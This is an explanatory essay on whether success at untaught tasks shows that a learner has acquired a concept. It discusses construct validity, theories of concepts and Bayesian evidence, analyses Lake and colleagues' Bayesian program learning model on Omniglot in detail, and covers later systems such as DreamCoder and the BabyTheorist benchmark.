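# Success on untaught tasks as evidence that a learner has acquired a concept

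## The argument from untaught tasks to concepts

When a learner succeeds at a task it was not trained on, observers often conclude that it has acquired a concept. Psychologists have long drawn this conclusion about children and animals, and computer scientists now draw it about neural networks. A concept, in this broad sense, is a mental or computational representation of a category, relation or rule that can serve many purposes. A representation is an internal state, such as a pattern of activity or a stored program, that a learner forms from its input and uses to respond. A trained response, unlike a concept, may work only on the task that produced it. Untaught tasks therefore seem to be a good way to tell the two apart, since a trained response should not transfer to new tasks.

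Suppose a woman sees one picture of an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle. She can then pick out another in a crowded car park, sketch one, name its parts and imagine a version with a seat, though nobody taught her to do any of this. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) started from a similar case in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. They observed that people can learn a category from a single example (one-shot learning) and use it in several ways, while the leading machine classifiers of the time needed many examples and could do little with a category except sort things into it.

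It is natural to say that the woman now has a concept of the vehicle. Written out, the inference runs:

1. The learner had training on task A and none on task B.
2. It succeeds at B.
3. Success at B requires concept C.
4. So training on A gave the learner C.

Each step can go wrong. Step 1 is a claim about the learner's whole history, which can be long. The woman has seen bicycles and scooters all her life, and a language model trained on a large share of the internet may well have met some version of B already. Step 2 needs enough trials to rule out luck, but the learner must not learn B from the trials themselves. An animal that gets food for each correct answer on B is being trained on B. Step 4 can fail even if the earlier steps hold, because the learner may have had C from the start. Finding out what A contributed requires a comparison with a similar learner that never practised A.

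The argument depends most on step 3, which is also the step that people most often leave undefended. It usually fails because the learner has used a shortcut, a feature or rule that gives right answers on the test without being the concept the test was meant to measure. For example, a student might have noticed that the longest option on a multiple-choice paper is usually correct. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Researchers in comparative psychology and education are familiar with the same problem.

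Designers of psychological tests call step 3 the problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures the hidden trait it is supposed to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) distinguishes three philosophical accounts of what validity requires. The first requires scores to correlate with measures of other traits in the pattern that a theory predicts. The second requires only evidence and assumptions good enough to support a given reading and use of the score. The third, which is the most demanding, requires that the trait exist and help cause the result. The argument from untaught tasks needs something like the third account. The argument is that the learner got B right *because* it had C, and a correlation between having C and passing B would not be enough to show this.

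### Four ways for a task to be untaught

"Untaught" covers very different distances from the training, and the distance changes what a success can show.

The smallest step beyond what was taught is to new examples of a known category. A child who has learned "dog" from twenty dogs calls a twenty-first a dog. Machine classifiers are routinely tested this way on held-out data, and hardly anyone treats a pass as proof of understanding. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that nobody credits a good X-ray classifier with an understanding of vision. Its score is evidence that it will do well on similar X-rays. If every diseased lung in the collection came from one hospital that stamps its films in the corner, a classifier could pass by detecting the stamp instead of the disease.

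The next kind of untaught task presents new categories in a practised format. The learner has done many small problems of one type and then gets another of that type with new content. This kind of training, called meta-learning, gives the learner an inductive bias, which is a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when several fit the data. Success within the format does not show whether the bias is broad or fits little beyond the practice set.

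In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on many tiny artificial languages in which some nonsense words stood for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating the preceding disc three times. Given a new language, the network could apply an operation to a colour word it had only seen alone, and they concluded that it generalised systematically, as people do. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) disputed this in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They took the version of the network that generalised best, kept the study examples and changed the question. Of 100 randomly generated questions, the network answered 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under only some and 25 under none. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. The network could not learn an operation that produced nine discs, or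 one that produced a single disc by leaving it unchanged. When they trained a new network without any operations that produced four discs, it could not reliably handle those either.

It is hard to credit that network with a concept of repetition, even though it had passed a test that seemed to require one. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give their new questions to people, so their comparison relies on a prediction that people would easily fill in the missing four. That prediction is very probably right.

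An untaught task can also require a new use of a known category. A learner that can already sort examples might have to draw one, define the category or repair a faulty example. Stored answers about which items belong to the category don't include instructions for drawing one, so any explanation that doesn't credit the learner with the concept must account for the drawing as well as the sorting. Success is therefore stronger evidence of a concept, provided the use is new to the learner. That condition is hard to meet with language models, because their training text contains many definitions and examples.

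Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven language models released by early 2025 could use the concepts they could define. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, a model still failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example to specification, and about as often when asked to edit one. On yes-or-no classification it was wrong in roughly 27% of cases, where guessing would be wrong in 50%. Much stronger models have since replaced all seven, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. They still show that a learner can have one use of a concept without the others, which would be very odd in a person.

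The untaught tasks that differ most from the training are those in a new domain. Suppose a bird learns to peck when two colours match, and the experimenter then plays it pairs of tones. The tones share almost no surface features with the colours, so a shortcut that depended on colour will not help. If the bird succeeds, the explanation must be fairly abstract, but it need not be the concept of sameness, because a bird that responds to low variety in whatever it is sensing would also pass. Failure in a new domain is weaker evidence that the bird lacks the concept than failure on a task closer to the training, because the bird might have the concept and not apply it to tones.

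### What counts as having a concept

Step 3 also depends on what sort of thing C is, which is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Concepts* (2005), by Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence, sets out the main positions. To compare them, suppose that a learner trained on some pictures of cats correctly sorts nine in ten new pictures into cats and non-cats.

Some philosophers, including Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny, take concepts to be abilities. Having the concept CAT might consist of being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. On this view, sorting cats from other things is part of having the concept, while on other views it is only evidence of having it. Successful sorting still doesn't show whether the learner has the rest of the ability, such as expecting a cat to breathe or to have had a mother.

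According to prototype theory, a concept is a set of typical properties, and something falls under the concept if it has enough of them. We can picture the concept of a cat as a region in a space whose dimensions are features, with the most typical cats near the middle. This suits neural networks well, since their internal states are points in a space with very many dimensions. On this view, the nine-in-ten result is good evidence that the learner has the concept, and the pattern of errors is better evidence. People are quicker to judge that apples are fruit than that plums are, so a learner with a prototype should likewise do worse on the odd-looking cats. But people know more about a kind of thing than how it typically looks. Even children say that a dog surgically altered to resemble a raccoon is still a dog. A learner with only a region of visual features could pass every photograph test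 and get this wrong.

Prototypes also combine badly. People think of a typical pet fish as brightly coloured, though neither typical pets nor typical fish are. Because of difficulties like this, many theorists lean towards a third account, in which a concept is a structured symbol, or a piece of a program, that can combine freely with others. The best-known form of the requirement that concepts combine freely is the generality constraint, which the philosopher Gareth Evans set out in 1982. Under this constraint, someone who can think that Ann is tall and that Bill is angry must also be able to think that Ann is angry and that Bill is tall. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, warn that philosophers have used the constraint for different purposes and that their arguments go wrong when they do not specify which version they mean.

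On this third account, the cat-sorting result is weak evidence of a concept. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on concepts gives the example of English speakers, who hear a sharp difference between the sounds *r* and *l* and sort them without effort. It does not follow that they have a representation of *r* that they could use in deliberate thought. Animal researchers often use "concept" in a weaker sense, to mean a response that generalises across a category or a representation that goes beyond what the animal can perceive. A pigeon may therefore count as having a concept in one field but not in another, based on the same data.

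The best-known argument for the structured account is from systematicity. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that certain abilities occur together. For example, anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". This is what one would expect if thoughts are built from reusable parts. If they are, an untaught recombination of those parts seems the right test of whether a learner has a concept, and a much better one than more photographs of cats.

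Even a perfect score does not explain why a learner behaves systematically, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained. Goodale and Mascarenhas show this with a language of only four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A lookup table that lists all four is completely systematic in its behaviour, but that doesn't explain why it has all four entries rather than three. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a survey, therefore treats systematic behaviour and systematic internal representation as separate questions. A lookup table is a less plausible explanation of success when the possible combinations vastly outnumber anything the learner could have stored, as they do in most real tests. But a network can avoid memorising and still use rules much narrower than the intended one.

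Fodor laid down five conditions that concepts must meet, and *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, by Lovering and Pavlick, turns some of them into tests for networks. Other theorists think it is a mistake to look for a single correct theory of concepts. Pluralists hold that a prototype, a small theory and a bare symbol can all belong to one concept, or that each is a concept in its own right. Edouard Machery concludes that psychology should drop the word "concept". Even those who keep the word should specify which of these things they mean when they claim that a learner "has the concept", because a test for one may not be a test for another.

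### How much a success is worth

Probability theory gives the inference a more exact form. For two competing explanations of a success,

posterior odds = prior odds × P(success | concept) / P(success | rival explanation)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, the only term that can shift the odds. It compares how often a learner with the concept would pass the test to how often a learner that works in the rival way would.

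In an invented example, there is a 20% chance before the test that the learner has the concept and an 80% chance that it relies on a shortcut, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. A learner with the concept passes 90% of the time, and one with the shortcut passes 60% of the time. The ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a success raises the odds to 1.5 to 4, a probability of about 27%. If the shortcut worked only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 18, and the same success would raise the odds to 18 to 4, a probability of about 82%.

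A crude rival to the concept could plausibly have a pass rate of 60%. In Lake and colleagues' handwriting test, which required finding a new character's match among twenty, a simple measure of distance between images was right about 61% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

Repeating the weaker test adds less evidence than it may seem to, because a shortcut that works on one item usually works on the next. If the shortcut carries the learner through all three tests or none, three passes raise the probability from 20% to 27%, the same as one pass. If the passes were independent pieces of evidence, they would raise it to about 46%. One test on which the shortcut and the concept give different answers provides more evidence than many on which they agree.

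This also explains why short exams work for people. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if no person who misunderstands the concept could answer all of them correctly. Such sets exist because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of systematic ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. In the formula, P(success | rival) is close to zero when the rival is a human misunderstanding. It may not be close to zero for a language model, which may misunderstand the concept in ways no examiner has seen. Passing the exam can therefore be weak evidence that a model has the concept, even if it is strong evidence that a student does.

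The opposite mistake is to count any unfamiliar method as a rival explanation. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, imagine a model that adds by a general procedure unlike the human one. This model can add, whereas a model that relies on an enormous table of memorised sums cannot, because it has no way to work out a sum that isn't in the table. An explanation competes with the concept only if it predicts a different answer in some cases.

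### Why failure is ambiguous too

Failure also proves little, because a learner can have a concept and still fail the test. Cognitive scientists describe this gap using Noam Chomsky's distinction, from linguistics, between performance, which is what a learner does on a test, and competence, which is the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with a student who passes by cheating without knowing the material and another who knows it but fails because of nerves. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet the standard under ideal conditions, so as not to assume that machines know things the way people do.

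Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes his examples from infancy. When psychologists show babies objects that rest on a surface and objects that float unsupported, the babies look longer at the floating ones, as if surprised, so they do expect things to fall. They also drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern for gravity, which might suggest that they lack this expectation, but they may drop the toys because they have poor control of their hands.

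A language model may also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the concept. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model prefers "every child has studied" to "every child have studied". One is to ask the model which sentence is better, and the other is to compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because answering a question about grammar takes more than knowing the grammar. Unequal test conditions can also hide a model's ability. In one study, people did better than language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore warns against concluding from one test that a model has or lacks a capacity.

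Incidental features of a test can raise or lower the score, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes makes them hard to detect. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found both effects on a single set of puzzles. Accuracy overstated the abstract reasoning ability of models that received the puzzles as text and understated that of models that received them as images.

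The formula also applies to failures, using the probabilities of failing instead of passing. In the sharper of the two invented tests, a learner with the concept passes 90% of the time and one with the shortcut passes 5% of the time, so a failure lowers the probability of the concept from 20% to about 3%. If the format were so awkward that even a learner with the concept passed only 30% of the time, and the shortcut's rate stayed at 5%, a failure would lower the probability only to about 16%. A success on the awkward test would still raise it to 60%.

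If someone attributes a failure to performance rather than competence, they are claiming that a particular obstacle hid the competence, and we can test that claim by removing the obstacle. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but perhaps they lack only a suitable vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the language's syntax. Because he failed even when he didn't need to speak, his failure is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the linguistic competence than their failure to learn spoken English.

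## Bayesian program learning: one concept, five uses

Lake and colleagues' 2015 study tested new uses of a category as well as sorting. They built a computer model that learns a handwritten character from one image, and compared it with people on five uses of what it had learned: recognising another example of the character, working out how someone drew it, drawing new examples, adding a character to an unfamiliar alphabet, and inventing characters freely. The model learns by program induction, which means it searches for a short program that explains the image. Its designers described every component and data source, so we can separate what the model learned from what they built into it.

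### Omniglot

The characters came from Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Lake and colleagues took printed alphabets from omniglot.com, an online encyclopedia of writing systems, and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to copy them with a mouse or trackpad. Some of the scripts, such as Hebrew and Korean, are in everyday use, others are historical, and a few are invented, including one from the cartoon *Futurama*. Each image comes with a recording of the drawn path, which shows the order and direction of the strokes.

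MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has ten categories with 6,000 training examples each. Omniglot has over 1,600 categories with 20 examples each, so Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, in *One-shot learning by inverting a compositional causal process*, likened it to MNIST with its rows and columns swapped. With so few examples of each character, a learner has to gain general knowledge of handwriting from some alphabets and apply it to others. Omniglot's designers therefore used 30 alphabets as a background set for the model to learn from and kept the other 20 for testing. The background set included Latin, Greek, Japanese, Korean, Hebrew and Tagalog.

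### How a program represents a character

Bayesian program learning (BPL) is a model that represents each character as a short program for drawing it. The program is partly random, so it produces a slightly different drawing each time it runs.

The program for a character shaped like a capital T has two strokes, a horizontal bar and a vertical stem, and a relation specifying that the stem starts partway along the bar. A stroke lasts from when the pen touches the page until it lifts. Brief pauses divide a stroke into sub-strokes, so an L drawn without lifting the pen is one stroke with two sub-strokes. Each sub-stroke is a smooth curve with five control points, and its general shape comes from a library of 1,250 common pen movements, or primitives. A new stroke can start at the beginning of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or at a position unrelated to it. The strokes describe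 the pen's path, not the muscles that move it, so a foot or a skywriting aeroplane could follow the same program.

The model distinguishes types from tokens. The type is the character T, and a token is one particular T that somebody drew. The probability of a type, written ψ, is

P(ψ) = P(κ) × ∏ P(Sᵢ) P(Rᵢ | S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁)

where κ is the number of strokes, Sᵢ is the i-th stroke and Rᵢ is its relation to the strokes before it. To make a token, θ, the model adds small random changes to the shape and size of the strokes and to the point where the stem meets the bar. It may also stretch or shift the whole character. Finally it turns the pen's path into an image, I, of 105 by 105 pixels, with some blur and noise. For M drawings of the same character, all of this multiplies together:

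P(ψ, θ⁽¹⁾, …, θ⁽ᴹ⁾, I⁽¹⁾, …, I⁽ᴹ⁾) = P(ψ) × ∏ P(I⁽ᵐ⁾ | θ⁽ᵐ⁾) P(θ⁽ᵐ⁾ | ψ)

The first factor, P(ψ), is how plausible ψ is as a character. For each drawing, P(θ | ψ) is how plausible the drawing is as a version of that character, and P(I | θ) is how well it matches the image. The T program is likely to produce a T with a slightly crooked stem, but very unlikely to produce a shape whose stem hangs from the end of the bar. A different program would explain that shape better. The program and the amount of variation the model allows therefore determine the edges of the category.

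### From one image to a program

In the tests, BPL receives only the image of a new character, with no pen recording. It has to find a type and a token that would make that image probable, and there are far too many possibilities to check one by one.

The search begins by thinning the lines to a width of one pixel, which leaves the T as three lines that meet at a fork. A simulated pen then moves randomly along these lines until it has covered them all. At a fork it usually goes straight on, because the probability of a move falls exponentially with the angle of the turn. Lifting the pen counts as a turn of 45 degrees, and going back over a line counts as 90. A pen that starts at the left end of the bar will therefore tend to cross the fork, finish the bar, lift and draw the stem separately, much as a person would. The search repeats this process until it has 150 candidate drawings or 100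 distinct strokes. It then divides the strokes into sub-strokes, matches these to primitives and keeps the candidates that score best. It adjusts them to fit the original image more closely, tries other stroke orders and directions, and ends with a handful of programs.

Lake and colleagues show the result for one of their characters, whose five best programs scored −505, −593, −655, −695 and −723. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so a score nearer zero is better. The gap of 88 between the first two means that the best program is about 10³⁸ times as probable as the second.

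To decide whether a second image shows the same character, BPL keeps each program's type and refits the token, changing the size, position and wobble of the strokes to match the new image as well as it can. The classification score is log P(I⁽²⁾ | I⁽¹⁾), the log probability of the second image given the first. Leaving out an average over small variations of each program, the model approximates it as

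log P(I⁽²⁾ | I⁽¹⁾) ≈ log ∑ wᵢ × max P(I⁽²⁾ | θ) P(θ | ψᵢ)

where the sum runs over the five programs, wᵢ is the weight of program i, and the maximum is over tokens θ. For the same character, a matching image scored −646, and images of two other characters scored −1,276 and −1,794. BPL chose the match by a very wide margin.

### The five tests

In the recognition test, people and models had to match one image of a new character to one of 20 characters from the same alphabet. The test used ten alphabets from outside the background set, with 40 trials per alphabet. Forty people each did one trial per alphabet, so nobody saw the same character twice. The error rate was 4.5% for people and 3.3% for BPL, or about 18 and 13 errors in 400 trials. This difference is too small to show that the model is better than people.

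Neural networks did worse. A convolutional network, the leading kind of image classifier at the time, had an error rate of 13.5%. It had learned to tell the background characters apart, and its internal activity served as the measure of how alike two images were. A Siamese network, trained to judge whether two images show the same character, had an error rate of 8.0%, although its developers had ten extra alphabets for tuning it. A third network, built for learning from few examples, had an error rate of 34.8%. Later networks reached much lower error rates on easier versions of the test. But these three networks learned from the background images alone, while BPL also had the pen recordings, so the comparison does not show how much of BPL's advantage came from its design and how much from better data.

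The other four uses have no single right answer. Lake and colleagues tested them with "visual Turing tests", in which human judges see work by people and by the model and say which is the model's. Judges who cannot tell the difference will be right 50% of the time.

In the test of generating new examples, nine people drew their own version of each character after seeing one image of it, and BPL also drew nine versions. Judges identified the machine's set 52% of the time, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than chance. The experimenters had matched the sizes of the drawings by hand and rendered every pen path in the same ink, so judges couldn't use size or ink to identify the machine's set.

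To test parsing, which means breaking a character into the strokes that made it, the experimenters showed judges short films of a person and of BPL drawing the same character. The judges told them apart correctly 59% of the time, so BPL's choices of stroke order and direction were good but not quite human. Their accuracy rose to 71% when the experimenters randomised the order and direction of BPL's strokes, and to 67% when they played BPL's drawing backwards. Because the judges could clearly detect unnatural drawing, the 59% is much better evidence that BPL drew in a nearly human way.

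The fourth test showed people and BPL ten characters from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked for a new one in the same style. Judges trying to tell BPL's characters from people's were right 49% of the time. This is poor evidence that BPL had picked up the alphabet's style, because judges also scored 49% when Lake and colleagues assigned BPL's new characters to the wrong alphabets. That average concealed a difference that some judges could see. Of the nine judges in that condition who mentioned style, the four who correctly expected the computer to stray further from the examples scored 66%, and the five who expected people to stray further scored 43%. The result is better evidence that BPL can produce plausible new characters, since judges were right 68% of the time when a version of the model only redrew the given examples. A separate experiment, in which people and the model sorted characters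 by alphabet, found that BPL captured style about as well as people did.

In the last test, people and BPL invented characters with no alphabet to follow. The basic model fooled judges fairly well, as they identified its characters correctly 57% of the time. A version that reused strokes from characters it had already analysed did better, reducing this to 51%. In both invention tests, people had only three seconds to draw each character, because highly complex characters would have obviously come from a human. The limit was a reasonable way to make the comparison possible, but it also excluded complex characters that people could invent and BPL could not. The scores therefore show that BPL invents characters like the ones people invent in three seconds.

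### What the model was taught

Lake and colleagues fitted BPL to images and pen recordings of the 964 characters in the 30 background alphabets, and did not train it on any of the five tasks. They cut the recordings into about 55,000 sub-strokes and grouped these by shape into the 1,250 primitives. They also worked out how many strokes characters have, which primitives tend to follow which, and where strokes begin, mostly towards the top left. To estimate how strokes connect, they fitted about 1,600 programs to background images. Half of the strokes began somewhere along an earlier one, and about a third were independent of earlier strokes. They then refitted the same programs to other drawings of the same characters to estimate how much one person's version differs from another's.

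BPL was trained on recordings of people drawing characters, so it had something close to practice at drawing, even for characters it had never seen. Recognition is further from what it learned, because nothing in the fitting rewarded it for telling characters apart. The convolutional network, by contrast, was trained to tell characters apart and had no means of drawing them.

The five uses are less separate than they look, because each is a different question about one probability distribution. To recognise a character, BPL calculates P(I⁽²⁾ | I⁽¹⁾) for a given image. To draw a new example, it samples an image from the same P(I⁽²⁾ | I⁽¹⁾). To parse an image, it looks for a probable type and token given that image, and to invent a character freely, it samples a type from P(ψ). Anyone who has the full distribution can in principle answer all of these questions. The five successes are strong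 evidence that the distribution is a good one, since a distribution that was right only about which images match would soon produce strange drawings. But because they all depend on the same distribution, they are not five independent pieces of evidence that BPL has a concept of each character.

BPL uses one program for a character to recognise, parse and draw it. The designers did not have to train a new system for each use, though some uses needed additions. This counts in BPL's favour if concepts are structured representations with many uses.

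The designers had to change the programs' weights for the task of drawing new examples. Because the best program is usually so much more probable than the rest, BPL would have drawn nearly every example from it, making the nine drawings too alike. The designers replaced the real weights with ones that depended only on rank, so the second-best of ten programs counted half as much as the best. They attributed the problem more to the model than to the search, meaning that the fitted distribution was overconfident about how a character should be drawn. They made a small adjustment even for recognition, comparing images in both directions because this had worked better in pilot runs. They fitted the example's program to the test image and the test image's program to the example.

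Inventing a character for an alphabet needed more. The basic model creates each character independently, so nothing ties the characters of one alphabet together. The designers added a non-parametric prior, a rule under which the stock of stored strokes grows with the characters seen and new characters tend to reuse it. With J strokes in store, the chance of making a fresh one is

α / (J + α)

With α set to 0.001 and ten stored strokes, BPL makes a new stroke only about once in 10,000 times, so its new characters are almost entirely new arrangements of old strokes. A further rule stopped it from reusing all the strokes of any one example, since people were told not to copy.

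There was also a fault to correct. Left alone, BPL produced characters whose strokes overlapped too much or ran off the page. The designers measured overlap and size in real characters and in the model's own, and reweighted its inventions to match:

P̄(ψ) ∝ P(ψ) × f₁(ψ) f₂(ψ) / (g₁(ψ) g₂(ψ))

Here f₁ and f₂ are how common a given overlap and size are in real characters, and g₁ and g₂ are how common they are in the characters BPL generates. This correction was used only for the two invention tasks. It shows that BPL's general model of a character, P(ψ), was good enough to recognise and redraw characters but not to invent them. The 49% and 51% scores are for BPL with this correction.

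### Removing parts of the model

Lake and colleagues also removed parts of BPL to see what each contributed. One version could use only a single continuous stroke, so it could not build characters from parts. Another lacked what BPL had learned about which shapes, sizes, positions and connections of strokes are likely. It could still draw any stroke, but it treated every way of drawing a plus sign, however odd, as equally likely in advance. A third allowed drawings of the same character to vary three times as much as they really do. The table gives the error rate for recognition and, for the other tests, how often judges identified the machine. The free invention figures are for the basic model, which did not reuse stored strokes.

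| | Full model | Single stroke | No learned stroke preferences | Too much variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition (errors) | 3.3% | 14.0% | 3.5% | 11.0% |
| New examples (judges correct) | 52% | 65% | 54% | 80% |
| New character for an alphabet (judges correct) | 49% | – | 69% | – |
| Free invention (judges correct) | 57% | 68% | 64% | – |

The most instructive version had no learned stroke preferences. It recognised characters about as well as the full model, and judges found its new examples hardly any easier to tell from human ones. It fell well behind only when it had to invent a character for an alphabet. A recognition test alone could not have distinguished a model that had learned what characters are generally like from one that had not. Both versions pass that test about 97% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is about 1.

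The other two versions show that recognition did depend on the designers' built-in assumption that characters have parts, and on a realistic measure of how much drawings vary, which came from the data.

BPL could learn from much less data. Its designers refitted it twice using only five background alphabets, first with Latin, Greek, Korean, Early Aramaic and Balinese, and then with Latin, Greek, Sanskrit, Tagalog and Japanese katakana. Its recognition error rose only to 4.3% and 4.0%, while the convolutional network's rose from 13.5% to 24.0% and 22.3%. Judges identified BPL's new examples 52% of the time after the first set and 57% after the second. The result is impressive as engineering, and training on five alphabets is closer to the experience of a person who knows only one or two. As evidence about learning, the result can be read as showing that BPL makes good use of little data, or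 that it needs little data because its designers had already built so much knowledge of handwriting into it.

### Did the designers supply the concepts?

BPL's designers gave it strokes, pen lifts, four ways of joining strokes and a model of ink, so one could object that it did not acquire the concepts at all. The objection is largely right about handwriting in general. BPL could not have learned that people make characters by moving a pen, because it had no other way to describe an image. Lake and colleagues describe the causal part of the model as prewired, and suggest that a model with a further level of learning might acquire it. BPL did learn details, such as which pen movements are common, from the background alphabets.

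It is wrong about the particular characters. No designer wrote a program for any of the test characters, and none of them was in the background set. BPL found each program from one image. If a concept can be a drawing program, the evidence supports the claim that one image gave the model a concept of that particular character. But BPL's general knowledge of what a character is came mostly from its designers. Similarly, the adults who took the recognition test had been writing for decades, so they already knew what a letter is when they saw one image of an unfamiliar letter.

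BPL's concept of a character also leaves out some of what a person's includes. Its designers point out that the model has no explicit notion of symmetry or parallel lines and cannot mark a stroke as optional. A person can learn that a 7 is the same numeral with or without a bar across it. BPL cannot represent this, and a test that depended on it would probably soon show a difference between the model and people.

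The dispute over how much to build in widened after Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, argued that humanlike machines would need ingredients such as causal models and representations built from parts. BPL was one of their main examples. Botvinick (2017), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, agreed with the list of ingredients but wanted machines to build their own internal models, with as little human engineering as possible. This was partly because systems that learned for themselves had succeeded in object recognition, speech, translation and games, where more hand-crafted ones had struggled for years. That record is a good reason to expect that learned models will eventually do what BPL does, though it gives no reason to doubt that BPL represents characters as its designers say.

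Davis and Marcus (2017), in *Causal generative models are just a start*, objected instead that a theory of how images are produced is too narrow a basis for human reasoning. Seeing draws on geometry, physics and other knowledge of the world, and people often reason about objects, or about each other, without any detailed model of causes. This problem is easy to miss with handwriting, because a character's appearance, unlike a chair's, depends almost entirely on how someone drew it. Someone who could sketch any chair from one photograph, but did not expect it to hold a person's weight, would be missing most of what the concept is for. BPL's success with characters is therefore little evidence that the same method would capture concepts like that of a chair.

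In their reply to the commentaries, Lake and his co-authors linked the disagreement to old debates about nature and nurture and about symbols and networks. They said they would rather move past those debates than take a side. Their reply leaves open whether a system can find its own primitives, and researchers have since tried to answer that question by building such systems.

### Systems that learn their own primitives

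DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2020, was the best-known early attempt. It started with a small set of basic functions and a collection of problems, and alternated between waking and sleeping phases. In the waking phase, it searched for programs that solved the problems. In the sleeping phase, it saved pieces that its solutions had in common as new functions, and trained a neural network to guess which functions a new problem would need. The new functions became parts of larger ones. Given problems about lists of numbers, for example, DreamCoder built a function for finding the largest number, used it in another for finding the n-th largest, and used that to sort a list.

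DreamCoder goes further than BPL, which can recombine pen movements but never adds a new kind of instruction. But it still needs help to learn concepts. Its designers chose the basic functions, and each problem came as a set of examples that all followed the same rule. Models of how children learn to count, which also search for programs, make similar assumptions. A child who watches things fall, melt or break does not see these events already grouped by the physical law that explains them.

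Baek, Baek and colleagues (2026) removed both kinds of help in *BabyTheorist*, a benchmark made of small coloured grids. A hidden program changes one grid into another, for example by rotating an object, moving it up by its own height or shifting its colour to the next in a fixed order. Learners see 250,000 before-and-after pairs at each level, without being told what the operations are or which pairs share a program. They then face tasks with two to five pairs that share a program, plus a new grid that they must change in the same way. To move up a level, a learner must get 80% of the new grids exactly right.

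A description can fit every example and still fail on a new grid, so giving the learner a new grid tests whether its description works beyond the examples. If the objects in the examples are all two cells tall and move up two cells, "up by two cells" and "up by its own height" both fit. Only an object of a different height can distinguish them.

Baek and colleagues measured how often this happened in the simplest tasks, which had one object and one operation. One of their learners, Cont-Mono, describes each change as a single list of numbers that can take any values. Another, Disc-Mono, has to pick one entry from a learned list of 40. A third, NEO, describes a change as a sequence of operations from a learned list of 30 and applies them in order. A fourth is an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, which gets some further training on each task's examples before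 it answers.

| Learner | Explained every example | Got the new grid right | Explained every example but failed on the new grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cont-Mono | 34.69% | 26.18% | 23.51% |
| Disc-Mono | 73.97% | 75.51% | 8.48% |
| NEO | 97.54% | 96.49% | 2.36% |
| Transformer | 99.95% | 13.07% | 86.92% |

The percentages are shares of all 2,944 tasks, which makes Cont-Mono look better than it was. It explained every example in only about a third of the tasks, and failed on the new grid in roughly two-thirds of those. Disc-Mono failed in about 11% of the tasks whose examples it had explained, and NEO in about 2%. The transformer explained the examples most completely but gave the worst answers, presumably because its extra training let it memorise the examples.

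The ranking of the other three suggests, but does not show, that limiting a learner to a fixed set of reusable operations helps it find rules that transfer. The learners also differed in other ways, and Baek and colleagues did not test this feature in a controlled comparison. On tasks with two operations, where reuse ought to matter more, NEO was right 88.2% of the time and Disc-Mono 61.6%.

NEO still reached only the second of eight levels when there was one object, and failed the first when there were more. With two objects, it made the right change to the wrong object in about a quarter of the one-step tasks where only one object changed. In both examples of one such task, the object that changed was the rightmost and also the first in reading order. NEO changed the rightmost object in the new grid, but the hidden program required changing the first. This looks more like a reasonable guess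 about an ambiguous rule than a missing concept. A person might well have made the same guess. However, the training pairs had never followed a rule about the rightmost object, and a learner that had learned this would have avoided the mistake.

General-purpose models with no training on the grids did not pass either. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier language model from OpenAI, got between 51% and 64% of the first-level tasks right, depending on the version of the benchmark. In more than half of its wrong but readable answers, it drew the objects correctly but put them in the wrong place. It may have inferred the wrong rule or misapplied the right one, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

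The benchmark also directly measures how much supplying the primitives helps. Baek and colleagues built a learner that was given the true operations and a program for carrying them out, so it only had to work out which ones to combine. After training, it passed all eight levels of the simplest version. Even before training, its search procedure solved about 85% of the first-level tasks with one object. NEO scored about 86% on tasks of that kind after learning its operations from 250,000 pairs. Although the scores are similar, only NEO's is evidence that a learner acquired the operations from what it saw.

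## Neural networks on few-shot tests

BPL got much of its knowledge of handwriting from its designers. Neural networks that do well on Omniglot usually get theirs from meta-learning, in which they solve thousands of one-shot problems with other characters before the test. Whether a high-scoring network has a concept of each new character depends on how far its skill extends beyond the practice problems and on what else it can do with a character it has just seen.

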